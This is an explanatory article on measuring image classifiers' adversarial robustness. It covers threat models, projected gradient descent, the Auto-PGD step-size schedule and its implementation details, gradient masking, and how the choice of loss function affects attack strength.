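# Adaptive gradient attacks as a measure of neural networks' adversarial robustness

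## What robust accuracy is and how a projected gradient attack estimates it

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images mostly lack it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

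Researchers measure a network's robustness by searching around each image in a test set for a small change that causes an error. The share of images that the network still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradients in steps of fixed length. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the standard adaptive version, Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls.

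A network with high accuracy on ordinary images can have a robust accuracy of zero. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report results for WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 0% under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

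### Which changes count as small

The evaluator has to decide in advance which inputs an attack may use. Croce and Hein call this rule the threat model and write it as the set of valid inputs within a distance epsilon of the original. An image is valid if every pixel value is between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 255 on the scale that image files use. An adversarial example is any member of this set that the network misclassifies, provided that the network classified the original correctly.

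A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. The most common setting for this dataset limits the attacker's change to epsilon = 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest absolute entry. The attacker may therefore change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, while a value of 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11 because brightness can't be negative. The allowed images form a box around the photograph, minus any part that falls outside the valid range.

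The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its allowed set is a round ball. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 radius of 0.5, with pixels on the 0-to-1 scale. Within that ball, an attacker can change a single number by half its range, while the l-infinity box limits each change to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 stays within the box but has an l2 length of 1.74, far outside the ball. Neither set contains the other, so a score under one norm cannot substitute for a score under the other.

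Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use "threat model" more broadly, to cover the attacker's goal and knowledge as well. In the standard evaluation, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong classification and knows the network's architecture and weights. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real attackers poorly, but they defend the practice because a network that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though one that withstands them may still fail under those conditions.

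### The attack as an optimisation problem

If each number in the dog photograph can take 17 levels, the box holds about 10^3780 images, which is too many to check. The attacker therefore uses a loss function to guide the search towards images that the network misclassifies.

A network's last layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). For an image whose correct class is k, the cross-entropy loss is

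L = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

This is near zero when the correct class has almost all the probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image, subject to the threat model:

maximise L(x′) over all valid x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The loss is a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong prediction. In a ten-class problem, a probability below 0.1 for the correct class guarantees an error, but a probability of 0.3 results in one only if another class has a higher probability.

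PGD climbs this loss step by step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts at the photograph or at a random point in the box and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of 3,072 slopes. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. α is the step size, and P is the projection, which replaces any point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it.

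*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the step as the direction v, of norm at most 1, that gains the most loss, v · ∇L. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker can set each entry of v independently between −1 and 1, so the best choice is the sign of the gradient, +1 where the slope is positive and −1 where it is negative. A pixel with a tiny slope therefore moves as far as one with a steep slope. Under the l2 norm, the best direction is the gradient scaled to length 1. In the projection, the l-infinity version clips each number separately, while the l2 version shrinks the whole change until its length is epsilon.

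### One step by hand

Suppose a linear network with two classes receives an input of three pixels, at levels 100, 3 and 250. Epsilon is 8 levels and the step size is 2, the values Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The logit of the correct class exceeds the other by a margin of 2.0. Adding one level to the first pixel lowers this margin by 0.10, adding one to the second raises it by 0.05, and adding one to the third raises it by 0.20.

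With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.127 at the start, and the correct class has probability 0.881. The slopes of the loss are the slopes of the margin with their signs reversed, multiplied by the other class's probability, 0.119. They are 0.0119, −0.0060 and −0.0238, with signs +, − and −. A step of size 2 therefore changes the values to 102, 1 and 248. All three are within 8 levels of the original and between 0 and 255, so the projection changes nothing. The margin drops by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.7.

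The projection first matters on the second step, which would take the second pixel to −1.

| Step | Before projection | After projection | Margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100, 3, 250 | 2.00 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 102, 1, 248 | 102, 1, 248 | 1.30 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 104, −1, 246 | 104, 0, 246 | 0.65 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 106, −2, 244 | 106, 0, 244 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| 4 | 108, −2, 242 | 108, 0, 242 | −0.55 | 1.005 |
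| 5 | 110, −2, 240 | 108, 0, 242 | −0.55 | 1.005 |

The fourth step changes the prediction. The fifth doesn't move the input, because the search has already reached a corner of the box. If the correct class had started with a lead of 3.0, it would still have led by 0.45 at that corner. For a linear network, this would prove that no point in the box changes the prediction, because the lead is no smaller anywhere else in the box.

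A single step of 8 levels would have reached the corner at once. That shortcut is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the ancestor of PGD, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the FGSM change shifts its output by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, although no pixel moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

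Deep networks are only partly linear, though, so the slopes change on the way to the corner, while FGSM uses only the slopes at the starting point. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed and credits Kurakin and colleagues with the next refinement, which takes several smaller steps and clips the result to the same epsilon. Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD is nearly the same procedure with a random starting point. It rarely needs many steps against an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues attacked a standard network for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, at epsilon 4/255 and needed a median of three steps per image.

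### Why the score is an upper bound

If an attack finds a misclassified image inside the box, the network is not robust on that photograph, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the altered image. If the attack finds nothing, the box may contain no adversarial example or the search may have missed one, and we can't tell which from the failed run alone.

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists. Doldo and colleagues note that checking this is computationally intractable in general. The measured robust accuracy is the share for which a particular attack found none. Every image with no adversarial example counts towards both figures, so the measured figure can never be lower than the true one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the term. They used it to mean accuracy under PGD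 with a fixed step, so the attack was part of the definition.

The upper bound on the robust accuracy of their own CIFAR-10 network fell as the attacks got stronger. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At an epsilon of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that includes two forms of Auto-PGD, on a released version of the model and measured 44.04%. The FGSM figure therefore overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 12 points.

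Therefore, if two valid attacks on the same network and images give different estimates of robust accuracy, the lower estimate is closer to the true value. An attack that goes outside the box or the pixel range can also give a low estimate, but that estimate is not a valid upper bound on the true value.

Comparing two networks is harder, because the same attack may estimate robust accuracy well for one and be far off for the other. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between true and measured risk a network's obscurity to the attack. Under the original style of evaluation, the PixelDefend defence scored 75% on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255, against 47% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Stronger attacks reversed the ranking, reducing PixelDefend's score to below 10% while hardly changing the other.

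Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier proves for individual images that no allowed change alters the prediction. The exact problem is NP-hard, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) point out in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the networks that resist attacks best are generally difficult to certify. On one network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the two approaches give similar results, with a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack.

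### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The method of Mądry and colleagues is adversarial training. The developer attacks each training image and trains the network to classify the perturbed version correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over images of [ max over allowed x′ of L(θ, x′) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The trained network's robustness depends a good deal on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large epsilon, the network learned to classify the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces correctly but had no robustness to PGD.

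A network can also defeat a gradient attack without being robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term gradient masking for defences whose gradients are useless for generating adversarial examples. For example, a network might first round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. Its output then changes only when a pixel crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it never leaves its starting point. Moving the right pixels across a threshold may still change the prediction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on masking of this general kind, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Masking often shows detectable signs, such as a random search succeeding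 where the gradient attack fails.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In Auto-PGD, "adaptive" describes the step size, which changes according to the search's progress, but the procedure is the same for every network. In security research, an adaptive attack is one that a person redesigns for a particular defence after studying how it works. Carlini and colleagues use the word in this second sense, for which "defence-specific attack" is a less ambiguous name.

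On the rounding network, Auto-PGD would make no progress on the flat surface and would keep halving its step size to no effect. A defence-specific attack would instead compute the slopes as though the rounding were absent, which would give it a direction to follow immediately. This is one of the techniques Athalye and colleagues developed.

Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their developers had already tested with defence-specific evaluations, and concluded that attacks tailored to a defence cannot be automated. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence and do not claim that it automates tailored attacks. An evaluator can also combine both kinds of adaptation by working out a suitable loss for the defence by hand and letting Auto-PGD set the step size.

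## How Auto-PGD sets its step size within a fixed budget

With ordinary PGD, the evaluator has to choose a step size and a number of iterations, and the measured robustness depends on both. With Auto-PGD (APGD), the evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, which is the budget. APGD starts with a step size equal to the width of the allowed box and checks at set intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

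### Three faults in ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein designed the procedure to correct three faults in PGD: its step size is fixed, its steps don't depend on how many iterations are available, and they don't depend on whether the loss is rising.

A fixed step causes trouble even on a function of one variable with a single peak. Take f(x) = −|x − 0.3|, which is highest at 0.3, and start at 0 with steps of 0.25 in the direction of the slope. The first step reaches 0.25 and the second goes past the peak to 0.5. The slope there points back, so the third step returns to 0.25. The search then bounces between 0.25 and 0.5 for as long as it runs, and a thousand steps get no closer to the peak than one. Halving the step and restarting from the best point breaks the deadlock:

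| Step size | Points visited | Best point so far | Distance from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, … | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.125 | 0.375, 0.25, 0.375, … | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.0625 | 0.3125, 0.25, 0.3125, … | 0.3125 | 0.0125 |

A search with a small fixed step of 0.01 would also reach the peak, but only on the thirtieth step. With a budget of ten steps, it would end at 0.1, which is 0.2 from the peak, while the bouncing search came within 0.05 on its first step. The best fixed step therefore depends on the budget and on the shape of the loss, and the evaluator doesn't know that shape in advance.

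Under the l-infinity norm, PGD also ignores the gradient's magnitude and uses only its sign. The gradient shrinks near a smooth peak, so steps proportional to it would shrink too, but PGD's steps don't. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the sign step as a gradient step with a step size that depends on the current gradient, and points out that this can prevent convergence even on convex problems. On the smooth function −(x − 0.3)², for example, sign steps of 0.25 bounce between the same two points as before.

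When the step size is constant and nothing is random, each point determines the next, so a search that returns to an earlier point repeats the same loop until its iterations run out. Doldo and colleagues stop PGD runs early when they detect such a loop, which saves computation without weakening the attack.

The second fault is that the number of iterations is a poor measure of the attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and that extremely small steps give no better result in the end. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, ran PGD with increasing budgets against a CIFAR-10 network of their own. They measured a robust accuracy of 79.80% with 10 steps, 77.90% with 20, 76.51% with 50 and 76.10% with 100. Even with 100 steps, PGD missed many adversarial examples,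 because images that they had perturbed to fool a different network reduced the accuracy to 70.59%.

The third fault is that PGD keeps the same step size whether its recent steps raised or lowered the loss.

### The update and its momentum

Auto-PGD computes each new point in two stages. Under the l-infinity norm they are

z = P( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · (z − xₜ) + (1 − α) · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

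The first line is an ordinary PGD step, with the step size now written as η. The second line adds momentum. The momentum weight α is 0.75, so the update combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement. The first iteration has no previous movement, so its new point is z.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the box, which is 16/255 when epsilon is 8/255. From any starting point in the box, a step this long moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge or past it, and the projection returns any pixel that went past to the edge. The first step therefore lands on a corner of the box unless some pixel's gradient is zero. On the three-pixel linear network of the previous section, Auto-PGD would reach the corner at 108, 0 and 242 in one step, while PGD with steps of 2 needed four.

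Suppose a pixel starts at level 100 and may range from 92 to 108. A positive slope sends it to 116, and the projection returns it to 108. If the slope there is negative, the plain step leads to 92, the opposite edge. With momentum, the pixel moves to

108 + 0.75 · (92 − 108) + 0.25 · (108 − 100) = 98

If the slope is still negative at 98, the formula gives 91 and the projection sets the pixel to 92. If the slope has turned positive again, the pixel moves to 103. Every plain step of this length ends on an edge of the box, but momentum lets pixels whose slopes change sign take values inside it. Pixels whose slopes keep the same sign stay at their edge. Croce and Hein say they keep some influence from previous steps because the early steps are large.

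Under the l2 norm, the initial step size of 2ε equals the diameter of the ball, so a plain step from any point inside it ends on or outside its surface.

The long first step also makes the starting point matter less. Auto-PGD usually starts from a random point, but the first step overwrites that position, so the start affects the search mainly through the signs of the gradient there. In *Less is More* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with and without the random start on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Against three adversarially trained networks, with cross-entropy loss under the l-infinity norm, the attack succeeded on 28.6%, 38.8% and 40.3% of the images without the random start, and on 28.6%, 38.8% and 40.0% with it.

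After every step, the attack stores the new point if its loss is the highest so far. When the step size is halved, the search returns to the stored point. The network may still classify that point correctly, because a high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee an error. The published code therefore also checks the prediction at every point it visits, and counts the attack on an image as successful if the network misclassifies any of them.

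### The two tests for halving the step

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, Auto-PGD tests two conditions on the steps taken since the previous checkpoint. It halves the step size if either condition holds.

The success test counts the steps that raised the loss compared with the point just before. It halves the step size if

number of improving steps < ρ · number of steps since the last checkpoint

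with ρ set to 0.75. A search that climbs steadily improves on nearly every step and keeps its step size. One that jumps back and forth across a peak, as in the toy example, improves on about half its steps and fails. The threshold of three quarters is midway between these two cases.

A search can raise the loss on most steps without improving on its best value. Suppose the loss runs through 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, drops back to 1.0 and repeats. Four steps in every five raise the loss, which is enough to pass the success test, but the best value stays at 1.4. To handle such cycles, the stagnation test halves the step size when the best loss hasn't improved since the last checkpoint and the step size didn't change at that checkpoint. The second condition prevents stagnation alone from halving the step size at two checkpoints in a row, so a newly shortened step has more time to produce a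 better point. The success test can halve the step size at every checkpoint.

After Auto-PGD halves the step size, it resumes the search from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein reason that shorter steps make the search more local, so it should stay near the best point. The step size can't grow again within a run.

The rule for halving the step size doesn't depend on how the attack chooses its direction. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps the initial step of 2ε and both tests for halving, but takes its direction from the conjugate gradient method, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions.

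### Checkpoints for 100 iterations

Croce and Hein set the checkpoints as fractions pⱼ of the budget N. The first fractions are p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.22, and the rest follow from

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06)

Each checkpoint is at iteration pⱼ · N, rounded up. The first period takes 22% of the budget, and each later period is shorter than the one before by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%. The next periods therefore take 19%, 16%, 13%, 10% and 7%, and the last two take 6% each because another full reduction would give 4%. The running totals give pⱼ values of 0.22, 0.41, 0.57, 0.70, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.99, and one more period would exceed the budget.

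The table below shows the schedule for 100 iterations and an epsilon of 8/255. Its last column gives the step size if the attack has halved it at every checkpoint up to that point.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Success test halves at or below | Smallest possible step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 16 improving steps | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 14 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 11 | 2/255 |
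| 70 | 13 | 9 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 7 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 5 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 4 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 4 | 0.0625/255 |

At the first checkpoint the threshold is 0.75 · 22 = 16.5, so Auto-PGD halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps improve the objective. Eight halvings reduce the initial step of 16/255 to 0.0625/255, a sixteenth of one pixel level. The last halving has little effect because it comes one iteration before the end.

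The fixed step of 2/255 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 is within this range, but Auto-PGD can't reach it before iteration 57, so it uses longer steps for more than half of its iteration budget.

Auto-PGD fixes its checkpoints in advance, but whether the step shrinks at each one depends on the loss. Some other schedules lower the step size regardless of progress. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one in which the step falls from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve, so it is always ε halfway through a run. Auto-PGD's step at that point may be 2ε, ε or ε/2, depending on the image.

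### Why a larger budget starts slower and ends higher

Croce and Hein describe the schedule as a gradual move from exploration to exploitation. The attack first takes long steps to search the whole allowed set for promising regions, then takes short steps to increase the objective as much as possible within the best region found.

Starting with a large step and shrinking it later can help Auto-PGD find a higher loss. Suppose epsilon is 8 levels and the loss along one direction has a low peak 3 levels from the original value and a much higher peak at 7 levels, with a dip between them. A search with steps of 2 levels moves from 0 to 2 and then to 4, where the slope points back, so it never gets past the low peak. A step of 16 levels ends at the edge, 8 levels out and just past the high peak. Steps that large can't settle on the peak, but Auto-PGD stores the point. Once the step has shrunk to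 1 level, a restart from the stored point reaches the top at 7.

The large steps could also miss a region of high loss, because they sample the set of allowed perturbations without covering all of it. More exploration makes finding such a region more likely, and Croce and Hein cite the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD as evidence that searching widely helps.

Because the checkpoints are fractions of the budget, a larger budget lengthens both phases. With 1,000 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 220, 410, 570, 700, 800, 870, 930 and 990. There are still eight, so the smallest possible step is the same as with 100 iterations, but the attack takes ten times as many steps at each stage. The first 220 steps, more than twice as many as in an entire 100-iteration run, all have the full length of 16/255.

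At iteration 100, the shorter run usually has the higher loss because it has finished its local search, while the longer run is still taking large steps across the box of allowed perturbations. Croce and Hein observed this pattern on robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. With larger budgets, the best loss found rose more slowly but ended higher.

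An evaluator therefore can't stop a 1,000-iteration run at iteration 100 and treat the result as that of a 100-iteration attack. Adding steps to a finished run doesn't help much either, because its step size may already be a small fraction of a pixel level. To find out whether 100 iterations were enough, the evaluator has to start a new run with a larger budget.

### What happens with ten iterations

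The same scaling works badly when the budget is very small. With a budget of 10 steps, the first period would be 2.2 steps long and the shortest 0.6. An attack can't take a fraction of a step, so the formula rounds the checkpoints to 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.

The code rounds differently. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and software, hosts a copy of the authors' implementation in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. It rounds the length of each period down, with a minimum of one step, instead of rounding the checkpoints up. The two methods agree for 100 and 1,000 iterations but not for small budgets:

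| Budget | Checkpoints from the formula | Checkpoints in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2, then every step |
| 25 | 6, 11, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24, 25 | 5, 9, 12, 14, then every step |
| 50 | 11, 21, 29, 35, 40, 44, 47, 50 | 11, 21, 30, 38, 45 |
| 100 | 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93, 99 | the same |
| 1,000 | 220, 410, 570, 700, 800, 870, 930, 990 | the same |

With 10 iterations, the code tests the step size after the second step and after every later step. When the period is a single step, the success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the exact threshold of 75% doesn't matter. One step that fails to raise the loss is enough to halve the step size. Long steps rarely raise the loss every time, so the exploration phase may end after two steps. If every test fails, the tenth step is 0.0625/255 long, as short as the last step of a 100-iteration run.

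Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, runs its version of Auto-PGD for 10 steps by default. Its constants and rounding otherwise match Croce and Hein's code, which defaults to 100 steps. Croce and Hein also use 100 iterations for each Auto-PGD run in AutoAttack, and the smallest budget in their comparison is 25. A score from the library's default settings is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it doesn't follow the published protocol and is likely to overstate the network's robustness. The remedy is to set the number of steps to 100 and report it.

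### Other differences between the paper and the code

A few more departures matter to anyone writing a new implementation or trying to reproduce a score exactly, though none of them changes much in a 100-iteration run.

In the success test, the code halves the step size when the number of improving steps is less than or equal to the threshold, whereas the paper requires it to be strictly less. With 100 iterations, the two rules differ only at the third checkpoint, where the threshold is exactly 12. If 12 of the 16 steps are improving, the code halves the step size, but the paper's test leaves it unchanged. With 1,000 iterations, more of the thresholds are whole numbers, but the number of improving steps is less likely to equal the threshold exactly.

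The first success test also contains a small error. The code should compare the loss after the first step with the loss at the starting point, but in place of the starting loss it reads an entry that it hasn't filled yet, which contains zero. Cross-entropy is normally positive, so the first step counts as an improvement whatever it did. The DLR loss, Croce and Hein's alternative to cross-entropy, is never positive while the network classifies the image correctly, so a first step that leaves the prediction correct counts as a failure. The error affects one of the 22 steps in the first test at the standard budget, but one of only two with a budget of 10.

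The code skips the stagnation test at the first checkpoint, although the paper's definition would allow it there. The test would seldom matter at that point, because it would halve the step size on its own only if the loss fell sharply at the start and then rose on at least 17 of the 22 steps without getting back to its initial value.

Whenever the paper's pseudocode halves the step size, it also replaces the point it has just computed. No step therefore remains after the halving at iteration 99 to use the new size. The code, however, takes one more step after that halving, with the new size.

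The paper describes the attack for one image, but the code processes images in batches. Each image has its own step size, best point and test results, so a stalled search on one image doesn't shorten the steps on another. The code also uses the full budget on every image, even after it has found an error. Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 186 to 196 forward and backward passes per image for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on the three adversarially trained networks under the l-infinity norm.

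For the random start under the l-infinity norm, the code draws a random value for each pixel and rescales the values so that the largest change is exactly ε. Before the code clips it to the valid pixel range, the starting point is therefore on the surface of the l-infinity box. Under the l2 norm, the code first shrinks the change to length ε and then clips the pixels. The result is always an allowed image, but not always the nearest one, so this isn't a true projection.

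### Which constants are heuristic

Auto-PGD's only free parameter is the budget. Its fixed constants are the initial step of 2ε, the momentum weight of 0.75, the success threshold of 0.75, the factor of two by which the step is divided, and the values 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 in the checkpoint formula. The initial step has a geometric basis, since it is the shortest step that reaches the edge from anywhere in the box. Croce and Hein explain why they want a long first period and more frequent checks later, but they don't derive the values. They acknowledge that an evaluator could adjust these settings, but they fix them so that evaluators don't have to.

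In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) called the three numbers in the checkpoint formula "magic numbers" and looked for better ones. They ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, for 100 trials on each of five robust CIFAR-10 networks, aiming for low robust accuracy and high average loss. They chose 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08, which put the checkpoints of a 100-iteration run at iterations 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94. The first period is almost twice as long as in Auto-PGD, and the attack can halve its step at most six times.

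The new constants made little difference. Across the five networks and two loss functions, they lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.21 points relative to the original constants, and in one of the ten comparisons they raised it by 0.01. Another setting from the search, with a first period of 69% of the budget, also kept robust accuracy within 0.26 points of the original. These tests used Yamamura and colleagues' own conjugate gradient attack, and all five networks had the same basic architecture, so the result may not carry over fully to Auto-PGD. It still suggests that the exact checkpoints are not critical for ordinary robust networks.

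Fixed constants work less well on unusual networks. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) argue in *HO-FMN* that many attacks overestimate robustness because they use fixed loss functions, optimisers, step-size schedules and default settings. They propose optimising these choices for a different kind of attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In Croce and Hein's own tests, PGD with a constant step of 2ε beat Auto-PGD on some networks with gradient masking, which gives some support for such tuning.

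The case for fixed constants is that they take a decision away from the evaluator, because someone who proposes a defence has little incentive to search hard for the settings that break it. According to the project's README, on Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, fixed hyperparameters make tuning unnecessary for a new classifier. An evaluator who suspects that the schedule works poorly on a particular network can also run a tuned attack and keep the lower score.

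### Whether Auto-PGD is certain to converge

Croce and Hein criticise fixed-step PGD because it may fail to converge even on convex problems, but they don't prove that Auto-PGD converges either. A larger budget adds steps between checkpoints but no new checkpoints, so the step size can never fall below 2ε/256, or ε/128, which rules out convergence in the strict sense. On the toy function, a search without momentum would still end up stepping back and forth across the peak, but over a much shorter distance.

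This has no practical importance, because at epsilon 8/255 the shortest step is smaller than the gap between the pixel values an image file can store. The serious uncertainty is whether the search is near the right local maximum of the loss, and a proof that it converges to a nearby maximum would not resolve that.

The existing theorems are for other attacks. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) proves a convergence rate for an AdaGrad-style method, which scales the step for each pixel by the gradients accumulated there. Auto-PGD uses a single step size for the whole image and adjusts it by the progress of the loss, so the proof doesn't apply to it. To bound the gap to the highest loss in the allowed set, the proof also uses an inequality that holds for concave functions. A deep network's loss isn't concave, because it has many separate peaks.

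*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) shows that, on a neural network, plain PGD under the l2 norm with a small fixed step η will with high probability come within order √η of a local maximum of the loss after on the order of 1/η² steps. The network's width must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 520 million units, up to a constant factor. The radius ε must also be small, and the step size must stay below ε². At an l2 radius of 0.5, that limit is 0.25, while Auto-PGD starts with a step of 1.0. Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a local maximum, and the network may classify the image correctly there but misclassify it elsewhere in the ball.

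## Choosing the loss and the target class

The loss sets the direction of each Auto-PGD step, and on some networks the choice of loss changes the measured robustness far more than the schedule that sets the step's length does. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues that classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. They used Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum). With cross-entropy as the loss, the robust accuracy was 78.94% under all seven attacks. With the margin loss, which compares the correct class's logit with the highest wrong one, it was between about 40% and 42.3%.

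The averages over 43 networks with l-infinity defences show the same pattern less strongly. With cross-entropy, replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Then replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

For an image whose correct class is k, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

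∇L = (pₖ − 1) · ∇zₖ + Σ_{i≠k} pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

A step along the gradient of the cross-entropy tends to lower the correct class's logit and raise the others, with the most weight on the most probable of them. Suppose a network with four classes gives an image the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006, so the gradients of the four logits receive weights of −0.138, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. The cross-entropy is 0.149.

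Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the network's predictions, but the correct class now leads by 200 instead of 2. The probability of the second class falls to e^(−200), or about 10^(−87). Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, has no positive numbers below about 10^(−45), so the computer stores the probability as zero. The cross-entropy and all four weights become exactly zero.

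Under the l-infinity norm, a very small gradient would not hinder PGD, but a gradient of exactly zero stops it. The network then shows gradient masking, even if its developers didn't intend it.

Rounding distorts the gradient's direction well before the gradient disappears. If the factor is 9 instead of 100, the correct class leads by 18 and the second class has a probability of 1.5 · 10^(−8). Single precision can store that number, but it rounds the correct class's probability to 1. The correct class's gradient then has a weight of zero, while the second class's gradient still has a nonzero weight. The computed step therefore doesn't depend on how each pixel affects the correct class's logit.

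Croce and Hein tested this explanation on the network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They then attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using 1,000 test images and an epsilon of 0.031. All four versions classify every image identically, so they have the same true robustness. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make PGD work, and the measured robust accuracy fell steeply.

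### A high cross-entropy without an error

Cross-entropy's other weakness, that a high value doesn't guarantee an error, also affects networks with moderate logits. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class has 20.24%, so the attack has failed. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class has 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded. Yet the first has the higher cross-entropy, 1.196 compared with 1.057, so an attack that keeps the point with the highest loss would keep the failed one.

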